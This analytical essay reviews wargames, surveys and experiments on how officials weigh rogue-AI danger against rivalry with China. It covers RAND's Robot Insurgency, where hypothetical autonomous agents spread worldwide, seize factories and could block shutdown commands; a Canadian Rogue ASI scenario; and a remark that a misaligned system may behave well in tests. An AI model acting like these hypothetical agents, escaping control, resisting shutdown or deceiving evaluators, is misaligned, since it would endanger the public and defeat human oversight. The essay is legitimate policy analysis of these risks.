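They therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call no-regret options. These included strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. Players in all four runs also wanted to shut down systems at risk, but they doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, so they started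 from the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors.

The players said that if they couldn't tell whether a second wave of attacks was coming, they would lean toward stronger responses and toward preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

### After the reveal

A week later in game time, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

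All four groups now wanted to attack the agents, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data center to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four also said international cooperation was vital and had to include China. They wanted Washington to open a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI before a crisis like this, so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the problem.

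The players still saw China as a rival. They asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the chaos while the United States was responding to the attack. A player could consistently want both Chinese help against the agents and US forces on alert in case China took advantage.

Many players thought that the government's present capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response might be close to impossible once the agents had spread so far. The tools they found missing were mostly practical:

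- a way to analyze an unfamiliar AI model within days, probably with help from AI companies, which employ most of the people who can do it
- shutdown switches for robots and vehicles, perhaps physical ones, since an agent that controls the software could block a command to switch off
- backups for systems such as finance, food and health care
- a response plan, including rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in cyberspace

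One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet links that the rest of the response relied on. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree on what civilians should do. Some players wanted people to destroy dangerous machines themselves, as a kind of civil defense. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the government needed to end the crisis.

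In every run, at least some players also argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would take more AI. Even after AI agents in the scenario had killed people and taken over factories, these players wanted a plan to continue AI research through the crisis and field defensive systems quickly.

### Blaming a state for what a rogue system did

The Robot Insurgency runs are most useful for what they show about attribution, because blaming the wrong attacker could turn an AI accident into a war. If officials blame China for a rogue agent's attack, they lose the partner whose help would matter most and may start a conflict with it. The opposite mistake, blaming a rogue agent for a Chinese attack, gives Beijing time and perhaps access to American networks in the name of cooperation.

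A little algebra shows how certain an official should be before acting. Let *p* be the probability that China ordered the attack, *A* the harm from confronting China when a rogue agent did it, and *B* the harm from cooperating with China when China did it. Confrontation has the lower expected harm when

(1 − *p*) × *A* < *p* × *B*, which is the same as *p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

If wrongly confronting China would be three times as harmful as wrongly cooperating with it, an official should be more than 75 percent sure before confronting. If another strike may come within days, wrongly cooperating becomes more harmful. If it becomes as harmful as wrongly confronting, the threshold falls to 50 percent. The players reasoned similarly, saying that fear of further attacks would push them toward force. No-regret options help because they limit the damage while investigators look for better evidence.

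Investigators would have to determine who built or owns the agent and whether anyone meant it to attack, and the players asked for tools to do both. A Chinese model running on Chinese servers might have escaped from a Chinese laboratory without any order from Beijing. Chinese officials would face the same problem if an American agent got loose and damaged Chinese power stations. They would see American software attacking their country and have only Washington's assurance that it was an accident. Being able to discuss such an incident privately would be reason enough to have a back channel.

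Officials can also make the opposite mistake and treat an enemy's attack as a malfunction. In *Red Kraken*, an exercise by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, an AI agent played China against a US side. The agent first disrupted the contractors that move military supplies. As the US side defended against this, the agent switched to attacking the training data and inputs of the AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo. An officer whose planning software starts to send fuel to the wrong port may well assume that the software is malfunctioning.

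Fear of war with a strong opponent may keep officials from assigning blame hastily. CSIS researchers ran three wargames on simultaneous crises at home and abroad (republished by The Republic of Agora, 2025). They proposed a hypothesis for further games to test: players would choose a strong military response only after many deaths, and the risk of rapid escalation would restrain them more against a near-equal rival than against a country such as Iran. If they are right, the 26 deaths in Robot Insurgency may be too few to test how far a committee would go against China.

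RAND's game doesn't test that either, because its designers write both turns in advance. A group that advises mobilizing against China learns in the second turn that agents were responsible, but it doesn't have to deal with China mobilizing in return.

### When China may get there first

RAND's series also includes scenarios in which China is the main worry from the start. In Cyber Surprise, China gains a sudden AI advantage in cyberspace. Two Moonshots is directly relevant to how the two threats rank, because its players argued about the danger of AI itself and the danger of losing to China in the same meeting. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. In the first turn, US intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading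 US company says it has crossed the threshold to AGI and asks for direct government support.

The players heard the same briefing, but their advice differed according to how they weighed the two dangers. Those who put more emphasis on the danger of falling behind China than on threats to humanity recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the US advantage to reach an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues don't say how many players were in each camp, but their finding is still the best evidence from any of these exercises that how people rank the two dangers affects what they recommend.

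Players were also influenced by whether they thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did were more willing to consider measures that would help US developers but risk destabilizing relations with China in a crisis. They also favored a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who doubted that being first would matter much had less reason to accept such risks, even if they strongly distrusted Beijing. Two officials could therefore agree about how dangerous misaligned AI is and still disagree about racing to build AGI.

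The two scenarios produced different kinds of urgency. In Robot Insurgency, people were already dead and the players had days to act. In Two Moonshots, they had up to a year, and how rushed they felt depended largely on what they took "AGI" to mean. RAND set both timelines, so the difference doesn't show that officials find rogue agents more urgent than a Chinese lead.

Players also directed their aggression at different targets in the two exercises. Before the reveal in Robot Insurgency, they discussed military action against China if it was responsible, and afterward they discussed using electromagnetic weapons against the agents. The more hawkish players in Two Moonshots wanted to counter a research program that hadn't yet hurt anyone. Many proposals there were milder, domestic measures: investing in AI companies, loosening energy regulation, and giving AI laboratories access to sensitive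 or even classified government data.

The players in the two exercises differed most clearly in how much risk from American systems they would accept. In Two Moonshots, the players who wanted to speed up would accept more risk to stay ahead. In Robot Insurgency, the players wanted to switch off large parts of their own country's infrastructure, even though they knew this would do serious economic damage. A visible disaster made shutdowns acceptable, at least in a game. But some players wanted more AI for cyberdefense, so even a disaster may not settle the argument about speed. RAND's own researchers advise preparing for both dangers. A discussion of RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* recommends that the government look for possible routes to a "wonder weapon" and plan for loss of control and technological surprise.

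*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, based on a later RAND scenario. A virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and armed groups hurry to get similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, which is close to debating whether the technology or the enemy is the problem. The capability they most wanted was better biological surveillance and early warning, which, like the no-regret options in Robot Insurgency, is useful whichever side of that debate is right.

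European officials faced another obstacle to acting against their own side's AI, a conflict of interest. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran the Day After format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who played cabinet ministers. Criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' own government had funded its developer. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a strategic asset. The ministers also had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they had to rely on the developer's assessment. A government would face the same conflict of interest if a national champion's model escaped control, though no agent went rogue in this scenario.

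### The Canadian exercise

Canada's government took part in an exercise that covered both dangers. On March 26, 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, gathered about 30 people in Ottawa, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. Participants discussed what different futures would mean for national security rather than managing a crisis. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports the results.

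The organizers built the futures from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves by 2030 (five possibilities), whether people can control it (two), and how many developers are at the frontier (three). That makes 30 combinations, from which they chose five:

- **AI Stall:** AI barely improves but becomes more reliable and spreads widely.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI is very capable, mostly controllable, and perhaps one breakthrough away from AGI.
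- **Hypercompetition:** two or more parties, such as the United States and China, control superintelligent AI.
- **Hyperpower:** a single party controls it.
- **Rogue ASI:** nobody can control artificial superintelligence (ASI).

The organizers favored extreme futures because they considered them harder and more neglected, and they wrote that governments are least prepared for the fastest progress. That judgment shaped the exercise before the officials arrived, so the prominence of superintelligence doesn't show that Canadian officials already considered it their top priority.

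In the report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota list six major security risks without ranking them. Two are forms of loss of control: people gradually losing their place in decisions, and a rogue superintelligence, which the report calls an existential threat. Three others concern rivalry or power: falling behind through slow adoption, war between AI superpowers, and worldwide tyranny by whoever controls the technology. The sixth is malicious use.

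Four of the five futures assume that people can mostly control AI. The organizers thought that human control of superintelligence was highly unlikely, at least if it arrived soon. They included Hypercompetition and Hyperpower, the two futures that depend on such control, because some companies and policymakers are hoping for it. Officials who accepted the organizers' doubts would have to treat both futures as likely to turn into Rogue ASI, so racing a rival to superintelligence would probably lead to loss of control.

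Precarious Precipice describes the trade-off as a matter of how quickly and widely a country adopts AI. Moving too slowly leaves it behind in intelligence, defense and the wealth that pays for both, while adopting AI too widely risks failures in critical systems and gradually hands over its decisions to AI. Even a government that knew the right pace might be unable to keep to it, because its competitors face the same pressure. Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that countries may have to agree on limits.

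The workshop's recommendations go well beyond anything in RAND's accounts of Robot Insurgency or Two Moonshots. One is to prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the global risk tolerable. This is probably partly because Canada has little prospect of winning a race between superpowers, so it would give up less if the race stopped. CIGI's program also exists to reduce global risks from AI. The report includes a disclaimer that not all participants necessarily agree with its contents.

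A Canadian commentary from August 2026, *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, cites the exercise and suggests one reason for ranking loss of control lower. It lists four major risks from advanced AI and argues that the other three could all arrive before AI surpasses human intelligence. This argument is reasonable for a rogue superintelligence but works less well for gradual loss of control, which the Ottawa scenarios place in a world without AGI.

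### How far the exercises measure a ranking

Only 17 of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency runs took part as current or former officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the 17 officials were in the fourth run, while the third had one current or former government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. So when Smith and colleagues report what participants in all exercises wanted, they are describing think-tank opinion at least as much as government opinion. RAND also invited mainly people whose work involved AI or who had shown an interest in it, much as the 2026 survey did.

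A facilitator led every discussion, and the players chose among options the designers had drafted. The material for the first turn of Robot Insurgency mentioned military options against "implicated state actors" and shutdowns to contain AI agents, so players who discussed China and rogue AI were partly responding to suggestions. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, which was sensible for improving the discussion but makes the groups harder to compare.

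Above all, the designers of any exercise choose the danger, and Smith and colleagues say they chose to "lean into" the risk of loss of control. Players who hear that rogue agents are taking over factories will try to stop them, however unlikely they thought such an event was, so their response doesn't show how they rank that threat against others. How often RAND runs each kind of game doesn't show how officials rank the threats either. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption, compared with four runs of Robot Insurgency.

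Donors to RAND's Robot Insurgency work included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Both have long funded work on AI risk. RAND says donors do not influence its findings. As with the survey, the funding better explains why the subject came up than what the players said about it.

An exercise designed to measure how participants rank these threats would start by varying only who is blamed for the attack. Every group would face the same attack, death toll and deadline, and the organizers would randomly choose whether the second briefing blamed a rogue American agent, a rogue Chinese agent or the Chinese government. The CSIS researchers wanted to do something similar in their own games by separating the effects of the death toll, the certainty of attribution and the strength of the rival.

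Each player would also have to rank the dangers privately before the briefing and after each turn. Otherwise a persuasive former general can win over the whole room, and the notes will show agreement. Because players in one room influence one another, 50 of them provide much less information than 50 people answering alone. To estimate the equivalent number of independent players, statisticians divide the total by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is how alike answers within a group are, from 0 to 1. With 12 players to a room and an assumed *r* of 0.3, the divisor is 4.3, so 50 players provide about as much information as 12 independent ones.

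The players would also need to face a trade-off, because an official who can recommend both better shutdown switches and faster AI research doesn't have to rank one above the other. The organizers could give each player a fixed budget to divide between containing American AI systems and keeping up with China, or ask whether to suspend a useful US model while a rival continued to use its own.

Finally, more groups would have to play. Suppose four groups play, two with a rogue agent and two with China, and exactly two of the four suspend the US model. Both suspensions would fall in the rogue-agent games by chance one time in six. With ten groups, five in each version, and exactly five suspensions, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 252. RAND ran Viral Uplift ten times, so it can organize that many games on a single scenario, though filling them with serving officials would be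 harder.

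## What officers, cadets and Chinese military writers say about unreliable AI

Surveys and experiments have included many more officers and cadets than RAND's crisis games did. The dangers in these studies are more ordinary: a system that misidentifies a target, kills civilians or fires without human supervision.

Nearly all of this research measures trust in a tool rather than how people rank dangers. An officer could distrust a targeting program and still fear the Chinese navy far more. The studies can show how much error officers tolerate, and how much human control they would give up, in return for better performance. One experiment also tested whether a rival's use of AI changes their views.

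### Senior officers and the price of autonomy

Lushenko (2026) reports in *AI, trust, and the war room* on an October 2023 conjoint experiment with officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The military draws its generals and admirals from this group, and most were between 36 and 55. Nearly 100 gave usable answers, according to an earlier article on the experiment for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

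Each officer read nine scenarios, all of which began with a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against "a peer adversary." Lushenko randomly varied nine features: the platform, its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, the civilians it killed, the soldiers it saved, its contribution to the mission, its regulation, and which other country had adopted it. The officers rated their trust in the technology from one to five. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use something because one expects it to perform reliably.

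He rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25. The table shows how much average trust rose or fell when one feature changed and the others varied at random.

| Change in the technology | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths: fewest to most | −0.31 |
| Precision: moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Regulation: none to international | +0.09 |
| Autonomy: shared control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
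| Purpose: strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission: medium to high | +0.05 |
| Platform: air, ground or space | No clear effect |
| Other adopters: allies, partners, China or Russia | No clear effect |

The effects in the table are on the same scale, so they can be compared. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09, while a high contribution to the mission raised it by 0.05 and maximum precision raised it by 0.11. On these averages, officers would trust a very accurate, fully autonomous system about as much as a moderately accurate one that shares control with a human. Many of them may value human control mainly as a protection against error. If so, they would probably loosen it as a system's measured accuracy improved, which would be a mistake if the system were misaligned but behaved well in tests.

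Strong performance was not always enough to win officers' trust. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.12 when the technology was meant to carry out strikes. Officers also gave lower ratings to any system that killed more than about 20 civilians, however much it contributed to the mission. One officer wrote, "Human interaction is vital and AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision." Another would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

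Lushenko calls service members skeptical, but nearly all the average trust scores he reports are above the neutral midpoint of 0.5. Trust in even fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59. Trust fell below the midpoint, to 0.47, only at the highest civilian death toll.

He also emphasizes international oversight, though US regulation scored almost the same (0.66 against 0.67). The officers seem to have wanted the technology regulated, whether by the US or internationally. Regulation may appeal to them partly because it protects them from blame. Officers who favored congressional approval of military AI tended to trust it more, and Lushenko suggests that political approval could shield commanders when something goes wrong.

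Adoption by other countries is the feature that matters most for comparing the two dangers. Officers did not trust AI more when China or Russia used it too, though Lushenko had expected them to. Their trust stayed at around 0.65 whoever else had the technology, and a lack of oversight reduced it even when they knew that an adversary was adopting the same technology. A few officers felt less confident when an adversary was adopting it. One pointed out that if China had adopted the technology, China might also have developed ways to counter it.

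Taken at face value, this means a rival's progress doesn't make officers less demanding about error and oversight. No other study of officers comes closer to measuring that trade-off, but the result is weak evidence. Every scenario already included a peer adversary, so officers had a strong enemy in mind even when the other adopter was France. With six countries and a little over 800 ratings, each country came up only about 140 times, too few to detect a small effect. More importantly, Lushenko asked officers about their trust in the technology, not about whether to field it. A rival's use of a technology may be a reason to field an unreliable American version, but it doesn't make that version more reliable.

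Lushenko (2023) warned in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, that officers may approve systems they don't trust. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, an Army War College podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, he suggested that senior officers have been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" because military leaders describe AI as essential to keeping an edge over an adversary. If he is right, fear of an adversary affects which systems officers approve, and a survey about trust would miss that effect. The conjoint experiment didn't test this explanation.

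By contrast, a 2017 study by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found that soldiers who direct air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire, as Lushenko recounts for the Modern War Institute. These soldiers wanted more human control when the enemy was close. Drone operators disputed the finding.

It is also unclear which kind of AI the war college officers had in mind. The 2026 article presents the results as evidence about AI in "strategic-level" decisions, such as those leaders make in a crisis, while the Modern War Institute article applies the same data to working alongside machines on the battlefield. The second description fits better, since the scenario is about an army using a new technology in a war and doesn't involve advice to leaders. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from one level to the other, but invites researchers who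 disagree to run a version that is explicitly about strategy.

### Cadets and their future commanders

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentify more targets, particularly when those systems contributed the most to the mission.

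Lushenko doesn't attribute the cadets' greater tolerance of error to misplaced optimism, but the comparison can't show what does explain it, because cadets and officers differ in age, rank and experience. Cadets, for example, have never had to answer for a mistaken strike. If they keep these attitudes as they rise, the senior ranks will become more tolerant of error, but the gap will close on its own if command experience changes their views.

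Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, warned in the same podcast against deferring to young people just because they grew up with computers. People who are used to a technology may understand it better, or may have stopped noticing its flaws. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Sparrow and Lushenko, questions the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI.

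More worryingly, Lushenko concluded from that research that cadets could be trained to trust and support "minotaur" warfare about as much as they now trust AI used for strategic decisions. In minotaur warfare, an AI makes the decisions and human soldiers carry them out, so an army organized that way would have deliberately given up control to AI.

### Following bad advice at West Point

Trust ratings don't show what people do when a machine is wrong. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when one's own judgment or other evidence should overrule it. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university.

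Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by checking its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look and some features were partly or fully hidden. They gave a first answer, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and whether its source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it.

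In the easier rounds, where players could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for civilians. The denominators include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

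The civilians were also much worse at the task. In the practice rounds they averaged 52 percent correct, about what guessing would produce, while the cadets averaged 77 percent. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, even if it turns out to be bad. The cadets were still less likely to follow bad advice after an adjustment for practice scores. But neither background in AI nor attitudes toward it predicted who followed bad advice, so the study doesn't show what made the cadets more resistant. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that training to reduce automation bias could be effective, but the experiment had no untrained cadets for comparison.

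Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, the rejection of machine advice even when it is good. This can be just as deadly. They cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it. Cadets and civilians scored almost the same on this measure, at 44.4 percent and 45.1 percent.

That figure is probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the player's first answer. But each cadet played five easy rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so the total number of easy rounds with AI advice should be about

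236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

The paper counts 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the player. If so, a cadet who identified a plane correctly and kept that answer after the AI confirmed it would count as averse to algorithms. This is less of a problem for the automation bias result, which counts only players who switched to a wrong answer.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the source of advice was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it wasn't, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. In real life it often would be, but in this game the source described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one.

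The experiment probably understates the danger of a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. A cadet who plays ten rounds has little time to become complacent. The game also couldn't capture errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the machine gave no warning.

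The cadets answered questions about AI in general too. Kahn and colleagues report net agreement, the percentage who agree with a statement minus the percentage who disagree:

| Statement | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | 87.7 | 72.5 |
| AI is exciting | 79.5 | 61.6 |
| They worry about the dangers of AI | 36.2 | 16.2 |
| AI is more accurate than humans | −6.9 | 26.6 |
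| AI is sinister | −32.8 | 6.9 |

Defense One reported that about twice as many cadets as civilians were worried, but net scores can't show that. Net agreement of 36 could mean that 68 percent agreed and 32 percent disagreed, and net agreement of 16 could mean that 58 percent agreed and 42 percent disagreed.

Cadets were both more enthusiastic and more worried about AI than civilians, and they mostly rejected the idea that it is sinister. They seem to think of it as useful equipment that makes mistakes. That view prepares them well for ordinary errors, but may prepare them less well for misalignment.

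### Australian trainees and loss of control

Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, asked future officers directly about loss of control. In early 2019 they surveyed more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24. The trainees rated how much each of 13 risks and 10 benefits influenced their willingness to go into combat alongside robots.

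| Risk | Share rating it "important" |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate targeting and identification | 86% |
| Safety | 83% |
| Loss of human control | 75.5% |
| Unclear accountability | 59.4% |
| Weaker command authority | 53.8% |
| Weaker unit cohesion | 45.4% |

Loss of control came third among the risks the trainees rated, behind two kinds of ordinary failure. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that the trainees worried more about robots going "rogue" than about who would take the blame. That is plausible, but "loss of human control" could also mean a jammed radio link. The trainees also rated each risk separately, so they could give one a high score without giving another a lower one.

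Between 83 and 89 percent of respondents rated the benefits of protecting Australian forces, allies and civilians as important. Only 26.5 percent said the same of lower costs, and fewer than 12 percent said it of reducing harm to enemy fighters. None of the risks that Galliott and Wyatt discuss comes from an enemy's AI, so readers can use the survey to compare the dangers of one's own robots with each other, but not with the danger from a rival.

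The trainees were less willing to deploy with robots that had more autonomy. The vast majority would deploy with a robot under full human control. Support fell to 51.7 percent for one that could decide to use force in predefined areas, following programmed rules. Galliott and Wyatt say a majority would refuse to deploy with a fully autonomous weapon, but their figures for each service work out to about 47 percent, with many others undecided. About 13 percent were fully willing to do so.

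This survey is from 2019, before large language models had any military role, and the trainees were judging armed robots. Their answers are a poor guide to how officers feel about software that drafts plans or sorts intelligence, to which people may hand over decisions without noticing.

### What Chinese military writers worry about

No comparable experiment on Chinese officers is public, so the evidence about them comes from what they publish. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) focuses on 59 of them that discuss obstacles. People affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wrote 20 of these, defense industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12.

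Many Chinese military writers distrusted the AI then available. They wrote that it could not explain its outputs, that it failed in unfamiliar conditions and that an enemy could deceive it. Some feared that losing control of AI systems could escalate a conflict. Others worried about automation bias, attacks on friendly forces and civilian deaths. The writers also doubted China's ability to find faults in these systems. The PLA lacked testing standards, kept some of its data on paper and had no recent combat data, because China had not fought a war in more than four decades.

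Most of these Chinese writers also believed that the United States was ahead in military AI, while American officials worried that China would overtake them. The Chinese writers came closer than the American officers to ranking the danger of unreliable AI against the threat from an adversary. They called AI a double-edged sword and listed its risks, but still tended to favor building it because they saw it as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war. At least one urged caution in applying it. Their main remedies were better data, standards and testing, which would make the systems both safer and more useful in combat.

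Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so the sample can't show how common such worries are in the PLA. Many of the writers had no access to secret programs, and censorship may have removed the harshest criticism. Nearly all the articles predate ChatGPT.

Newer studies suggest these worries have lasted. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-related journals and newspapers, as well as statements by senior officers. They found that many PLA decision-makers were starting to recognize that adopting AI would be difficult and could create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. The PLA's long-term goal was still to match or surpass the US military by mid-century.

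Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles published from January 2018 to June 2026 in the *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of China's top military body. Articles insisting that a human commander keeps the final decision over AI, or responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of that growth reflects greater coverage of AI, since the share of AI-related articles that made this point rose only from 4.7 to 6.1 percent.

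The newspaper usually argues that only a human can bear responsibility for war. That argument would apply even to an AI that never made a mistake, so these articles are weak evidence that the PLA fears losing control. As Lim notes, they show what the institution will endorse in public, not what officers believe.

The *PLA Daily* has called for both speed and care in adopting AI. Liu (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* that an April commentary urged the PLA to integrate AI faster, pointing to its use in the US-Israeli campaign against Iran. In June, according to Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, the newspaper warned that AI models that bend facts to suit their users were a "severe threat" to operations.

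Official statements are harder to interpret. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) quotes a defense ministry spokesperson who said in March that weapons must stay under human control to avoid "technological runaway." This sounds like a fear of losing control, but it was also a convenient way to criticize a rival, since the spokesperson was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI.

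Lim describes research by Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who used thousands of procurement requests to show that the PLA was developing AI prototypes for targeting, cyber operations and decision support. They argued that China's leaders don't fully trust their own officers and may want AI to compensate for them. If so, the leaders may accept unreliable software because they consider it less of a risk than their commanders.

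Lim doubts that this would work, because software that relies on officers' reports is only as accurate as those reports. Xi Jinping's purges have removed five of the six members he appointed to the military's top commission in 2022, which gives the remaining officers good reason to exaggerate their units' readiness. Software that used their reports would repeat the exaggeration and make it look precise. Systems that rely on sensors, such as those that track submarines, are less vulnerable to this problem.

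The *PLA Daily* often discusses the quality of AI training data. It mentioned fabricated data 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from six in all of 2025. Lim found no article that connected the purges to bad data for military AI. The newspaper's writers may not have seen the connection, or they may know they can't blame Xi in print.

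## Nuclear command and the fear of accidents

US practitioners seem to fear someone using nuclear weapons by accident more than a deliberate attack. Of the 111 people who answered the 2026 survey, 42 chose to take its section on nuclear weapons, most of them specialists in defense or weapons of mass destruction. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, these respondents' written answers showed that they most feared a nuclear weapon being used by mistake.

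### What the nuclear specialists feared

The section dealt mainly with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Half the respondents thought the risks of putting current or near-term AI into NC3 outweighed the benefits. Only 21 percent, about nine people, viewed the idea positively, and the rest were neutral or had mixed views.

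Respondents also ranked their top three AI-related risks to nuclear weapons systems. Sixty-two percent included erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations, and the same share included automation bias under time pressure. Limited transparency, meaning operators can't see how the AI reached its answer, came next at 52 percent. Any of these could lead a careful officer to give the president bad advice without enemy interference.

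As with the survey's question about military integration, the wording led respondents to think about their own side's systems, and nobody had to compare a faulty warning with a Russian or Chinese first strike. The written answers are better evidence because respondents named the danger themselves. One feared "the launch of a nuclear weapon from errant data." Others described leaders trusting AI predictions of an adversary's response too much, or a weaker state's automatic retaliation system malfunctioning.

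Most of these scenarios still involve an adversary. Some respondents worried about spoofed data, which an enemy would have to plant, and 72 percent were at least moderately concerned that competition over AI in NC3 would intensify an arms race. They feared blundering into a war with a rival, which makes sense only if the rival is dangerous.

Several respondents thought they might come to trust a deterministic model, whose steps an engineer can trace, but could not trust a language model. One pointed out that operators "have no reliable way to independently confirm" an AI's input before a nuclear decision. Respondents would trust current AI with some protective functions but not with command authority, and almost none thought the US government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems. They saw the clearest benefit for AI in verifying arms control agreements.

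In the full sample, 96 percent said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 percent said AI should not autonomously control nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). Respondents agreed far more on these questions than on speed and safety, where they split almost evenly. But few respondents think a machine that decides to launch would be an advantage, so someone who fears China above all can support the human-decision rule without feeling that they are giving one up. The 96 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how much advantage respondents would give up for safety.

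### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never explode or launch otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). The two requirements conflict because many safeguards against unauthorized or accidental use also make it easier for an enemy to prevent authorized use. For example, a missile that needs a code from Washington cannot be launched if an enemy strike destroys Washington and nobody else has the code.

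All weapons involve some version of this trade-off, but a commander can usually accept a few failures of each kind, such as some rifles that jam and some that fire by accident. With nuclear weapons, a single failure on the "never" side could kill millions of people, and a visible weakness on the "always" side might tempt an enemy to strike first.

The "always" requirement also creates pressure to automate. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* that faster missiles were leaving a president too little time to respond, and that the United States might need an AI-based system to retaliate automatically. The Soviet Union had built a nearly automatic system, Perimeter, which reportedly left the final decision to a small crew in a bunker. An automatic system would reassure a government that fears a surprise attack, but it would also remove the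 people who have caught false alarms.

### Alarms that turned out to be false

Nuclear warning systems have produced several false alarms. On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. Fighters took off before officers checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles. Data from an exercise had got into the live warning system. The following June, a faulty computer chip generated reports of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five.

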